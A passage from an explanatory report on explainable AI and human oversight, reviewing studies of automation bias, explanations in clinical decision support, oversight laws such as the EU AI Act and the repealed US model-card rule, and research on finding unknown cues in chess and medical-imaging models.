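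Bansal and colleagues looked for tasks in which neither the person nor the AI was clearly better. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right about 84% of the reviews and 65% of the test questions, close to how well people did alone. Participants earned more for correct answers, and those judging reviews got a bonus only if they beat the AI.

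One group saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was usually highlighted words that had influenced the answer. For law questions, it was a short argument written by a person.

Seeing the AI's answer and confidence raised people's accuracy on beer reviews from 82% to 89%, which was better than the AI alone. With the words behind the answer highlighted, their accuracy was 88%. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy in any of the tasks. For beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to improve people's decisions when the AI was right and worsen them when it was wrong.

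Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw highlighted words did about 5% better than people who saw only the AI's confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes were obvious to most people in this task, so they may have learned to rely on it less. Participants also found out the right answer after every review, which few doctors do after a diagnosis.

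People liked some explanations that did not make them more accurate. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw explanations written by an expert called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. A company that surveyed its users might wrongly conclude that the explanations worked.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies have often tested professionals on tasks from their own work. The most favourable result comes from *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025). Eight professional sleep scorers marked arousals, which are brief disturbances of sleep, in overnight recordings. Sometimes they saw only the AI's suggestions, and sometimes they also saw its confidence and the signals that had influenced it. When they used the AI to check scores they had already made, this extra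 information improved their median performance at identifying arousals by about 30% over the suggestions alone.

Explanations may work particularly well in sleep scoring, because scorers can compare each suggestion with the brain-wave trace. But each condition used a different patient's recording, and the AI did best on the one used for transparent checking. It scored 0.85 there and 0.79 on the recording used for opaque checking, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises missed arousals more than false alarms. The researchers also judged the scorers against the clinical standard they had used to train the AI, so accepting more of its suggestions would tend to improve a scorer's result.

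Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, studied 16 clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics. The AI system they tested charts a patient's risk over time, lists the factors behind it and writes a recommendation. Clinicians felt more confident and found the work less demanding, but their accuracy was about the same as before, so the added confidence is a doubtful benefit. Senior clinicians examined the data more actively and tried to challenge the AI, whereas junior ones used it to organise their own analysis.

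Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, object that it is too narrow to judge these systems by whether doctors accept or reject their advice. They observed and interviewed six intensive care teams and asked 25 physicians to think aloud while deciding how to treat complex sepsis cases. Information from an AI could lead a doctor to consider another treatment or resolve a contradiction, even if the doctor didn't follow a recommendation. This is a reasonable point about sepsis, for which the best treatment is often uncertain. But the researchers asked how such information influences reasoning and when doctors find it useful, so their study provides little evidence about whether doctors catch mistakes.

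Other favourable results have similar limits. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports the benefit in its title, but the researchers included only cases in which the advice was correct. The literature review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's predictions and to 88.5% when they also saw heatmaps, but the further gain with heatmaps was not statistically significant. In another experiment in the review, with 118 non-experts, counterfactual images improved understanding, trust and satisfaction more than two attribution methods did.

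Experience may matter too. Kraft and colleagues cite research from 2023 in which explanations helped less experienced clinicians but not experts. Explanations can therefore help some people use good advice. The newer studies provide no clear evidence that explanations help professionals reject bad advice, so the older findings still stand, partly because few researchers have tested this again.

### Asking for people's own judgement first

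Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even against good evidence, may be weaker if people form their own judgment first. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had 1,000 new participants estimate every price before learning there was a model. Seeing the model's formula no longer made people worse at correcting its mistakes, but didn't make them better either.

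Kraft and colleagues also cite a 2021 study of "cognitive forcing", which means designing software to make people stop and think about its advice. Users often accepted the software's wrong suggestions unless it made them do this.

Sleep scorers who worked alone first and then compared their scores with the AI's were more accurate at counting arousals, but they took longer. Most of them preferred to have the AI's help from the start. A hospital that buys software to save time may be reluctant to make its staff do the scoring themselves first.

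### Showing uncertainty

A system can also show people when its confidence is low. In Bansal and colleagues' review tasks, seven of the AI's eight mistakes were among the 25 reviews where its confidence was lowest, so low confidence was a useful warning. In those cases, the researchers tried showing people arguments for both answers. People then agreed with the AI less often, but their overall accuracy didn't rise significantly. Doubting the AI helped only if they also found the right answer themselves.

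A model's confidence is a poorer guide to whether it is relying on a shortcut. A model that has learned from hundreds of records that asthmatics survive pneumonia may be very confident about the next asthmatic, because the records all support the same conclusion.

A stricter approach is to hide predictions that are likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians and cases of respiratory failure like those in the *JAMA* experiment. Some clinicians saw all the model's predictions. For others, the software replaced doubtful predictions with a message that the model "defers to you". The researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, so about 89% of the hidden predictions were wrong. The table covers only the conditions to which the hidden predictions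 applied.

| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Treated a condition the patient didn't have | Left a condition untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The mostly wrong predictions | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| A message that the model defers | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions stopped the extra unnecessary treatment, but clinicians still left more conditions untreated than they did without AI. They may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, although they had ticked a box confirming that it wasn't. Software that has to estimate which predictions are wrong would probably do worse.

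The comparison with unaided work is less reliable than the comparison between the two AI groups. The unaided cases always came first, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results. The researchers also report a problem with how the survey selected some cases.

### Training people on known failures

There is less evidence on training. In the 2025 experiment, when the model deferred, the share of conditions left untreated rose by 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used decision-support software before and by 13 points among those who hadn't. Experience might have taught the first group how to interpret such software, but they were also older and more likely to be physicians. Jabbour and colleagues didn't test whether the difference was statistically significant. They suggest formal training as a possible remedy but did not try it.

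The fourth apartment experiment comes closer to testing what happens when people are told about a known failure. Participants who were warned that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms corrected the model's price more than those who saw no warning, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that a second program could detect unusual cases and produce such warnings. This might work for an apartment with three bathrooms and one bedroom, but it would probably miss the asthma problem, because asthma is common among pneumonia patients. A warning about asthma would have to come from someone who already knew what the model had learned. Repairing the model would then be safer than relying on every doctor to remember the warning.

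### Laws that rely on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. Such policies often allow an agency to use a risky system if an official can override it, on the assumption that the official will recognise bad advice. Green argues that the evidence contradicts this assumption, because people tend to follow wrong recommendations and often override good ones.

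In his view, a policy that relies on this ability fails to protect people, makes a faulty system seem acceptable because someone is supposedly watching it, and shifts the blame for mistakes from the agency and the software company to the official. Zhu and colleagues cite a similar warning that clinicians may become "liability sinks", responsible for errors they could not understand or prevent.

Before agencies adopt an algorithm, Green wants them to justify using it and provide evidence that their planned oversight will work. The public should then be able to review the justification and the evidence. Under this rule, a hospital would have to test whether its doctors catch the model's mistakes, not just state that a doctor makes the final decision. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so the same criticism applies if nobody tests the overseers.

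Human deciders can still prevent errors even if Green's critique is right. In the 2025 experiment, clinicians who saw the mostly wrong predictions made the right treatment decision half the time, while the model alone would have been right only about 11% of the time. The clinicians prevented many errors, but they also made more than they would have without the model. An agency that counted only the errors its staff caught would overestimate how well its safeguard worked.

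### Review before release

Defenders of human checking can reply that these experiments mostly test a user who glances at one case. A designer or auditor who reviews a model before release has more time, can compare thousands of cases, and can alter an input to see how the output changes. Reviewers also know that their job is to find faults, unlike a doctor, who is there to treat the patient.

The apartment experiments support this reply. The researchers read the formula, saw how much it added for each bathroom, and invented apartments that would expose the fault. They say such a detailed analysis would have been harder with an opaque model. But showing participants the same formula made them less likely to correct the mistake.

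Explanations can still mislead reviewers. Bansal and colleagues cite research in which explanations led data scientists to overtrust models they were considering for use. The best-known successes, such as the copyright tag and the asthma rule, can't show how often reviewers miss a fault, because in each case someone found it. Green's demand for evidence should therefore apply to reviewers too, and an agency could meet it by testing them on models with planted cues.

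## Whether end users can understand what designers understand

The people who catch a model's faults before release usually know far more about it than the people who use it. One way to close this gap is the strong requirement, that anyone who acts on an output must understand everything about the system that its expert designer understands. Under the weak requirement, they need to know only enough to judge whether to follow that output in the case at hand.

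The main reason for the strong requirement is that the end user has to answer for the decision. If a doctor sends a patient home on a model's advice and the patient dies, the family will want to hear the doctor's reasons, and a low risk score by itself is a weak reason. The doctor also sees things the designer never will, such as a chest tube or a referral letter that contradicts the record. These may affect how far she should trust the output, but she can tell only if she knows how the system handles them. She is also there when the system fails, which may be at night, with no engineer on the ward.

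A doctor often has a few minutes for each patient, while a designer may have spent months on one model and years learning the statistics behind it. There is also too much for the doctor to learn, because she may use several systems, each with its own training data, test results and known faults, and a new version can make what she has learned out of date.

Even an end user who learned everything the designers know might not know enough to check the system. Poretschkin and colleagues point out that even AI experts find it hard to understand how neural networks produce their outputs. A doctor who knew everything the designers of the 1990s pneumonia networks knew would still not have known what those networks had learned about asthma. Full knowledge also doesn't guarantee that people will use it well, since those who could read the whole apartment-price formula were worse at correcting its mistakes.

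For a very simple model, the two requirements are nearly the same. Anyone who can apply the three-rule list to a defendant understands the whole calculation, though not the flaws in the data behind it.

### One X-ray tool, two requirements

Suppose a hospital uses a neural network that flags pneumonia on chest X-rays.

| Subject | What the strong requirement demands of the doctor | What the weak requirement demands |
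|---|---|---|
| The network | How its layers turn pixels into a score, and how training set the weights | What the score means |
| Training data | Every source, how people labelled the images, and which images they left out | Whether it included patients and machines like hers |
| Test results | Performance at each hospital and in each subgroup, with margins of error | How often a flag is right for patients like hers |
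| Cues | Everything the designers found out about the network's cues | Known wrong cues that could affect this image |
| Failures | Each known fault and its technical cause | Signs that the tool is failing now, and what to do instead |

The third row shows how much a user can do without the designer's knowledge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tool flags 90% of patients who have pneumonia and 10% of those who don't. Among 1,000 patients X-rayed in an emergency department where 30% have pneumonia, it flags 270 of the 300 who have it and 70 of the 700 who don't, so 79% of its flags are right. Among 1,000 in a clinic where only 3% have pneumonia, it flags 27 of the 30 who have it and 97 of the 970 who don't, so 22% of its flags are right. A doctor who knows the two error rates and how common pneumonia is among her patients can work out how seriously to take a flag without knowing what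 a neural network layer is. The designer knows the error rates but probably not how common pneumonia is in that clinic.

The fourth row is harder. No doctor could have discovered from a single image that side markers influenced the networks in the COVID-19 audit. A doctor can meet the weak requirement for such a cue only if someone with a designer's or auditor's knowledge has already found it and told her. The weak requirement therefore shifts the need for deep understanding from doctors to designers and auditors, and it protects patients only if they find such cues and tell doctors about them.

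In some jobs the user needs no explanation. Poretschkin and colleagues give the example of a door that opens when a camera recognises an employee's face. If the system misidentifies someone, a guard can look at the person and decide, and a list of the facial features that caused the error wouldn't help him. But a doctor deciding whether a shadow is pneumonia can seldom see the right answer just by looking.

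### Who gets explanations in practice

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020), the first study of how organisations used explanations, found that few explanations reached end users. It drew on interviews with about 50 people at about 30 organisations. About 20 of them were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation methods. The other 30 or so worked at companies, universities and non-profits, and described how their organisations used explanations.

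In Bhatt and colleagues' interviews, engineers and data scientists were the main audience for explanations, and they mostly used them to check a model before release. Of the eight example uses listed, five involved explanations for engineers. In the other three, the explanations went to loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators, who are end users in the sense that they act on a model's output. None went to a borrower or a patient. The most common method was to score the importance of each feature, usually with Shapley values. No one interviewed reported using an explanation of a whole model outside research.

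Several practical problems kept explanations away from end users. Some explanations took too long to compute while a user waited. Counterfactual explanations often described changes that could not happen. Companies worried that an explanation might let an outsider reconstruct private training data. Many companies had never decided what they wanted explanations for. One researcher said that senior managers strongly promoted explanations and that some organisations came to treat them as a formality.

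The most troubling obstacle was that explanations often disagreed with what experts in the field believed, partly because the models had picked up spurious correlations. Some organisations therefore had experts review each explanation before a user saw it, and many counted an explanation as successful if it came close to the expert's intuition. That is sensible if engineers respond to a mismatch by repairing the model. But if the organisation only adjusts or withholds the explanation, the user sees something reassuring while the model still relies on the spurious correlation.

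The sample was not random. Most of the organisations in the second group belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice, so they probably cared about explanations more than most organisations do. The interviews also predate the spread of large language models, which now give reasons for their answers to any end user who asks. But as the tests of stated reasoning showed, those reasons often leave out the cue that influenced the answer.

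### What experts and users ask for

Two years later, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, asked people what makes an explanation good for different purposes. They surveyed 35 experts in explanation methods, nearly all researchers, and 32 people recruited online who owned financial assets and imagined using an AI tool for their own investments. Both groups rated 12 qualities from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important). The table gives the combined averages for two of the purposes.

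| Quality of the explanation | Auditing a model | Deciding one case |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful to how the model works | 4.66 | 4.22 |
| Open about its own limits | 4.36 | 4.24 |
| Complete | 4.28 | 3.34 |
| Shows how certain the model is | 4.06 | 4.31 |
| Easy to understand | 3.60 | 4.07 |
| Helps the person decide what to do next | 3.34 | 3.97 |

Completeness drops by almost a full point between the audit and the single decision, which fits the weak requirement. Faithfulness drops much less. People deciding a single case will accept an incomplete explanation, but they still want it to be accurate.

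Liao and colleagues found no significant difference between experts and users in how the task changed their priorities, though the groups valued some qualities of explanations differently overall. Experts cared more that someone making a decision could ask follow-up questions, rating this 4.29 against 3.81 among users. Users cared more about explanations tailored to them, which they rated 4.09 for adjusting how a system works, while experts gave 2.94. Users cared less about brevity. For deciding a case, they rated it 2.84, the lowest of all 12 qualities, and experts rated it 3.31.

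That last result counts a little against the objection that users can't cope with detail. But these people were imagining using an investment tool at home, with no patients waiting. Liao and colleagues also warn that their samples were small and that what people say they want in a survey may not match what they do.

Users may also be unable to tell whether an explanation reflects how the system reached its decision, which is what they most want to know. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, distinguish explanations drawn from the process that made the decision from rationalisations, which another program constructs by observing the system from outside. They argue that engineers and domain experts care more about this difference than end users, who may find it impossible to see. When a service robot takes an unexpected route, they would even prefer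 a plausible explanation that the user accepts over a true one, but they demand the true one for accident investigations and legal compliance. A doctor reading a diagnosis is much closer to the investigator than to the robot's user, but she cannot check for herself whether the explanation is faithful, so somebody has to test the explanation method before it reaches her.

### Explanations for operators and for experts

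People who write standards for safety-critical systems mostly no longer expect one explanation to suit everyone. The assessment catalogue by Poretschkin and colleagues, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, has separate checks for transparency to users and affected people and for transparency to experts. For users, the level of detail has to match their qualifications, and the developer should test the explanations on people with similar training. A heatmap over blood test values might help a doctor, they write, but would mean little to the patient. For experts, the aim is to find weaknesses in the model, trace its errors and reproduce its outputs. In the catalogue's example, a car fails to detect a pedestrian, and investigators may need to follow the system's decisions closely.

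One of the suggested checks has the same weakness as the pointing game, because it favours heatmaps that highlight what people consider relevant. A developer whose model relied on a wrong cue might replace a faithful map with a more sensible-looking one that hid the fault. But the catalogue also includes a check that explanations reflect the model's errors, so an assessor who applied both would at least notice the conflict.

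In aviation and transport, the time available makes the difference even larger. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Thales, Renault and other companies, describes two kinds of operator. One takes over when an automated system hands back control. He has to understand the situation, why the system disengaged, what problem remains and what he can do about it, perhaps within seconds. He doesn't need to know the model's internal logic, and studying it could use up the time he needs to act. The other operator reviews a finished output, as a doctor reviews a model's diagnosis. According to the paper, she definitely needs to understand why the model chose that diagnosis over the others.

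So the weak requirement means different things in a cockpit and in a clinic. The companies behind the white paper have an interest in keeping certification manageable, but it is hard to see how a driver could use an account of a network's layers while the car drifts out of its lane. The white paper also reports that nobody could yet produce fully reliable explanations of the actual decision, and the later tests of faithfulness give little reason to think this has changed.

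The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) makes the same distinction in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. Developers, regulators and accident investigators get explanations of how the model was developed and what it did during an incident. Pilots and air traffic controllers get "operational" explanations, which have to arrive at the right moment and at a level of detail they can use while working.

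### What the law expects users to understand

In American law, some medical software can avoid regulation only if it meets a version of the weak requirement. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises clinicians doesn't count as a medical device, so it doesn't need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One condition is that the clinician can "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that she isn't meant to rely mainly on the software. The FDA's guidance suggests ways to meet this condition, such as describing in plain language the software's logic, the data behind it and the results of its validation. The January 2026 version keeps the condition but relaxes the FDA's approach to some software that offers a single recommendation when only one option makes clinical sense.

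This gives companies a commercial reason to explain how their software reaches its recommendations. But the exemption leaves out software that analyses medical images, so the X-ray tool could not qualify however good its explanations were. The condition also concerns what a clinician can review, which may be more than she actually reviews. The FDA recognised part of this problem in the 2022 version of its guidance, warning that automation bias increases in an emergency because people have no time to consider other information.

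Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The accompanying instructions must include information on accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it.

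This goes somewhat beyond the weak requirement, because an overseer has to know the system's general limits as well as how to interpret a single output, but it requires much less than a designer knows. Under Article 13, the instructions go to the hospital, which can pass on to each doctor the parts that matter to her. The articles were due to apply from August 2026, but the amendments of July 2026 delayed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, which probably include X-ray tools.

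### The American model card

For almost two years the United States had a more specific rule. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the health department, certifies software for patient records. Hospitals need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects what they are paid. From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to come with 31 facts about the tool, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The facts included who had built and paid for the tool, whom it was meant for, its known risks, the data it had learned from, how well it performed and how the developer would maintain it. People called this list the "model card".

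The card also had to show whether the tool used certain kinds of patient data, such as demographic details and social circumstances. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), end users had to be able to read the card in plain language, on the screen or through a link. Developers had to keep the card up to date and manage the tool's risks. Mondaq reports that the software could mark some of the facts as unavailable.

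A card like this describes a tool in general, so a doctor can't use it to explain one patient's score. She would have learned from it whether a model's developers had tested it outside the hospital where they built it, but she might not have learned that an order for antibiotics raised the sepsis score. The developer also filled in the card, so one for Epic's first sepsis model could have listed Epic's own figures instead of the much lower AUC that the Michigan team measured.

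In December 2025 ONC proposed to drop the model card. It cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's wish to deregulate AI, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The final rule, HTI-5, came out in October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December. ONC had planned to remove 34 of the 60 certification requirements but, after many objections, removed only 14. It still ended the model card. According to National Law Review, the rule abolishes the duties to provide the facts, to let users see and change them, and to manage the risks of predictive tools.

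The official text, HHS's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), lists the rule's general aims as reducing burden, giving developers and providers more flexibility, and supporting innovation. A passage quoted in Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) adds that developers will have "more time to support providers' specific technological needs". HHS estimates that the whole rule will save more than $1.5 billion. ONC also reasons that already widespread functions will survive without a mandate. That is plausible for a family-history screen that hospitals have used for years, but much less so for a card that developers had to supply for only two years.

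ONC's specific reason for ending the model card is that, according to developers, most clinical users did not engage with it. This is believable, since a doctor with five predictive tools would have had 155 facts to read. But the developers bore the cost of the cards, so they had an incentive to report low use. Low use at the bedside is also unsurprising for a document that is mostly about training data and validation. Those facts matter when a hospital chooses a tool or decides which wards may use it, and the people making those decisions may never open the card from a patient's record.

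The California Attorney General's Office (2026) objected to the proposal in February and compared the card to a nutrition label. The comparison suggests that disclosure might also improve tools by influencing developers, even if no doctor reads the card. A food company may change a recipe to avoid printing a bad number, even if few shoppers read labels. Similarly, a developer might test a model at a second hospital to avoid the embarrassment of reporting that it never had.

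Commenters on the proposal also warned that it would shift the work from developers to their customers, the hospitals and clinics, which would have to check products themselves and negotiate for what the rules used to guarantee. They said developers might start charging extra for features that had been compulsory. ONC replied that customers were probably already paying for these functions, and that separate prices would let them see the cost. It also assumed that developers would invest their savings in new technology, so hospitals shouldn't expect lower prices.

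Hospitals can still demand the same facts in their contracts. A large hospital group can probably insist on a model card, but a small rural hospital may have to accept what the developer offers. National Law Review notes that FDA rules and anti-discrimination laws may continue to apply to developers of predictive tools.

### How to find out whether disclosure changes decisions

Researchers can't tell whether a card was useful by counting how many clinicians opened it, because one reader on a purchasing committee might use it to keep a bad tool out of an entire hospital. They would have to look at what people did with the information.

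Researchers could begin with the committees. Each committee would consider the same few tools for the same ward, and a randomly chosen half of the committees would also get model cards. One tool would be seriously unsuited to the ward, which committees could learn only from its card. For a children's ward, it might be a sepsis model that its developers had trained on adults. If 20% of committees without cards and 40% of those with cards rejected the unsuitable tool, researchers would need about 80 committees in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. They should also count how often committees rejected suitable tools, in case the cards only made people warier of every tool.

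A second experiment, at the bedside, could compare a full card, a single line such as "not tested on patients under 16", and no information. Clinicians would see some patients for whom the tool's advice was right and others for whom the tool was unsuitable and its advice wrong. If the single line worked as well as the full card, that would support the weak requirement, and a hospital could give the other facts only to the people who choose its tools.

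After the repeal, some developers will keep publishing cards because their customers insist, and others will stop. Researchers could record now which tools have had outside tests, then check over the next few years whether developers who stopped publishing cards also ran fewer of these tests. The two groups will differ in other ways, since customers who insist on cards may also insist on good tools, so researchers should compare each developer's testing before and after the repeal. They would also have to save copies of the existing cards before developers take them down.

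## Checking known cues and discovering unknown ones

A hospital can warn its doctors about a wrong cue only if someone has recognised that the cue is wrong. Recognising this is easy for a copyright tag but much harder when a model relies on something nobody has studied, such as a faint pattern in a photograph of the eye that tends to occur with heart disease.

People can often verify a model by inspecting it, because they compare its cues with what they already know. A radiologist who knows what a hospital will use a chest X-ray network for can, without new patient data, accept cloudy lungs as a cue and reject a marker showing left or right.

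Unknown cues are those that existing knowledge neither supports nor rules out. Inspecting the model can show that it uses such a cue and that the cue is associated with the outcome in the training data. Further inspection cannot show whether the association also holds for patients elsewhere, so inspection yields only a hypothesis.

A shortcut and a real discovery look alike at first. Both raise the score on held-out data, and neither is in the textbooks. Suppose a network predicts heart attacks from photographs of the retina, and an explanation shows that it relies on a slightly darker ring around the optic nerve. Diseased blood vessels might cause the ring, or the heart clinic might use an older camera that darkens the middle of the picture. If all the heart patients in the data came from that clinic, no analysis of the model or the data can determine which cause is right. Someone would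 have to photograph the same people with both cameras to find out.

Asking an expert whether the cue makes sense doesn't help much, because a good expert can think of a reason for either explanation. She may also reject something true. Samek and colleagues want a human expert to be able to validate every far-reaching decision in fields like medicine, but they also admire AlphaGo's move against Lee Sedol that they say decided the game. A panel that checked the move against established play might well have rejected it.

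### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* looked inside it for concepts that chess players already use, and found many. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that players don't have.

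AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The researchers worked as follows:

1. They collected positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, preferred different moves. Whatever the stronger version had learned last was likely to be advanced.
2. For each position, they took the continuation AlphaZero chose and a worse one that it had considered and rejected.
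3. They looked for a direction in the network's internal numbers that separated the two continuations. Each such direction was a candidate concept.
4. They kept a candidate only if another network could learn it.
5. They then discarded candidates that human games already seemed to contain.

For the third step, they looked for the list of weights v with the smallest total size such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

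z⁺ₜ is the list of the network's internal numbers after t moves of the chosen continuation, and z⁻ₜ is the same for the rejected one. The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, which measures how strongly the concept is present. Keeping v small makes most of its entries zero, so that it picks out one idea instead of a mixture. An all-zero v doesn't count, because it would satisfy the condition trivially. For concepts that consist of avoiding something, the inequality reverses.

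To test whether a concept could be taught, the researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained this student on some of those positions and tested it on others. It improved much more than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

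To test whether a concept was new, the researchers summarised the network's internal numbers for AlphaZero's games and for grandmasters' games, then checked which summary could reconstruct the concept more accurately. They kept the concept only if the summary of AlphaZero's games was always more accurate. This removed another 27.1%, so about 17 out of 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

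Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers had no names for these concepts, and nobody told the grandmasters what they were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
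| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. In one puzzle, a grandmaster chose a natural developing move with his bishop. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a different square, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had picked. This seemingly pointless detour allows White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop later. White stands better after that sacrifice, but would be lost if the pawn had not advanced.

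Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It tested only four players, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. The players may also have learned from AlphaZero's solutions to look for strange moves in general, rather than learning these particular concepts. A comparison group that studied equally strange but unrelated solutions would have helped show which they learned.

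### Why chess is easier to check

A puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move. This is a reasonable standard in chess because there is other evidence that the moves are good. The rules are complete and known to everyone, AlphaZero beats the best human players, and anyone who doubts a move can play out the position with and without it as often as they like.

The same standard would be dangerous in medicine. Suppose doctors studied the 1990s pneumonia data in this way and were marked right whenever they agreed with a network trained on it. They would learn that asthma is a good sign, and their scores would go up. Successfully teaching a concept shows only that people can learn it, whether or not it is true.

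Nobody can send the same patient home and also admit her to intensive care to see which works better. Her outcome may take years to appear, and it depends on treatments that the records may leave out. Researchers can partly overcome these problems with randomised trials or by studying new groups of patients, but both are slower than replaying a chess position.

### Race in X-rays

Radiologists generally believe they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to do it, using patients' self-reported race as labels. The networks reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training data. They also reached 0.81 on mammograms and up to 0.96 on chest CT scans.

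The researchers tested the obvious candidates for the cue. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses gave 0.61 at most. Age, sex, disease and build together gave no more than 0.65. For the mammograms, breast density and age gave 0.61. When they clipped the brightest parts of the chest X-rays to remove information about bone density, the networks still scored about 0.95.

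The researchers also couldn't find the cue in any one part of the image. Networks usually did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with all of it. Covering the regions that heatmaps highlighted reduced the AUC, but never below 0.67. Some networks did well on images so heavily filtered that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays.

These networks were built to recognise race, so their success shows that the images contain information about race, but not that a network trained to find pneumonia uses it. Gichoya and colleagues write that models appear to use this ability in ways that lead to different health outcomes, but their experiments didn't test that. Later work makes it more plausible. MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* reports that the diagnostic models that best predicted patients' demographics also had the largest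 differences in accuracy between groups. This correlation is worrying, but it doesn't establish cause.

Researchers have since suggested several cues:

- **Brightness.** Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, investigated whether the information lies in how many pixels have each shade of grey, regardless of where they are. Such counts do carry some of it, although the average brightness had told Gichoya and colleagues nothing.
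- **How staff take the picture.** *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) reports that the settings and positions used to take X-rays play a part, and that correcting for them makes models less likely to miss disease in underserved groups.
- **Fat and image faults.** *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, a study of heart scans, found that networks mostly relied on areas outside the heart, such as fat under the skin and flaws in the image. They remained accurate with the heart removed from the picture, and became less accurate when the researchers cropped tightly around it.
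- **Other patient characteristics.** In ultrasound videos of the heart, according to *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted age and sex well at new hospitals but not race. What success they had with race seems to have come from characteristics that differ between racial groups in the data.

*RadDiff* (2026), which uses AI to describe in words how two sets of X-rays differ, concludes that race prediction depends largely on non-biological cues. That fits most of this list, but fat under the skin is part of the body, and one hospital's habits can't easily explain the good results at new hospitals in 2022. There may well be no single cue. Four years after the first result, researchers have several good partial explanations but no complete one.

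### Sex and heart risk in retinal photographs

Eye doctors couldn't tell a man's retina from a woman's. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues at Google trained networks on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients. The networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97 and age to within about 3.3 years on average. They also predicted who would have a heart attack or another serious cardiac event within five years, with an AUC of 0.70.

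The last result, 0.70, was about as good as the 0.72 from a standard risk calculator that includes age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. The network could get much of the way to 0.70 just by predicting age and sex from the photograph, without having found anything new about hearts. Heatmaps highlighted blood vessels when the network predicted age or blood pressure, which is sensible, but they couldn't show which features of the vessels mattered.

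Delavari and colleagues (2023) investigated the cues for sex more thoroughly. They examined explanations of a neural network and listed 14 ways in which male and female retinas might differ. They found significant differences for 9 of the 14 in a separate set of photographs, and 5 of those 9 held up in another set. In male eyes, for example, the network of blood vessels was longer and had more branches, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

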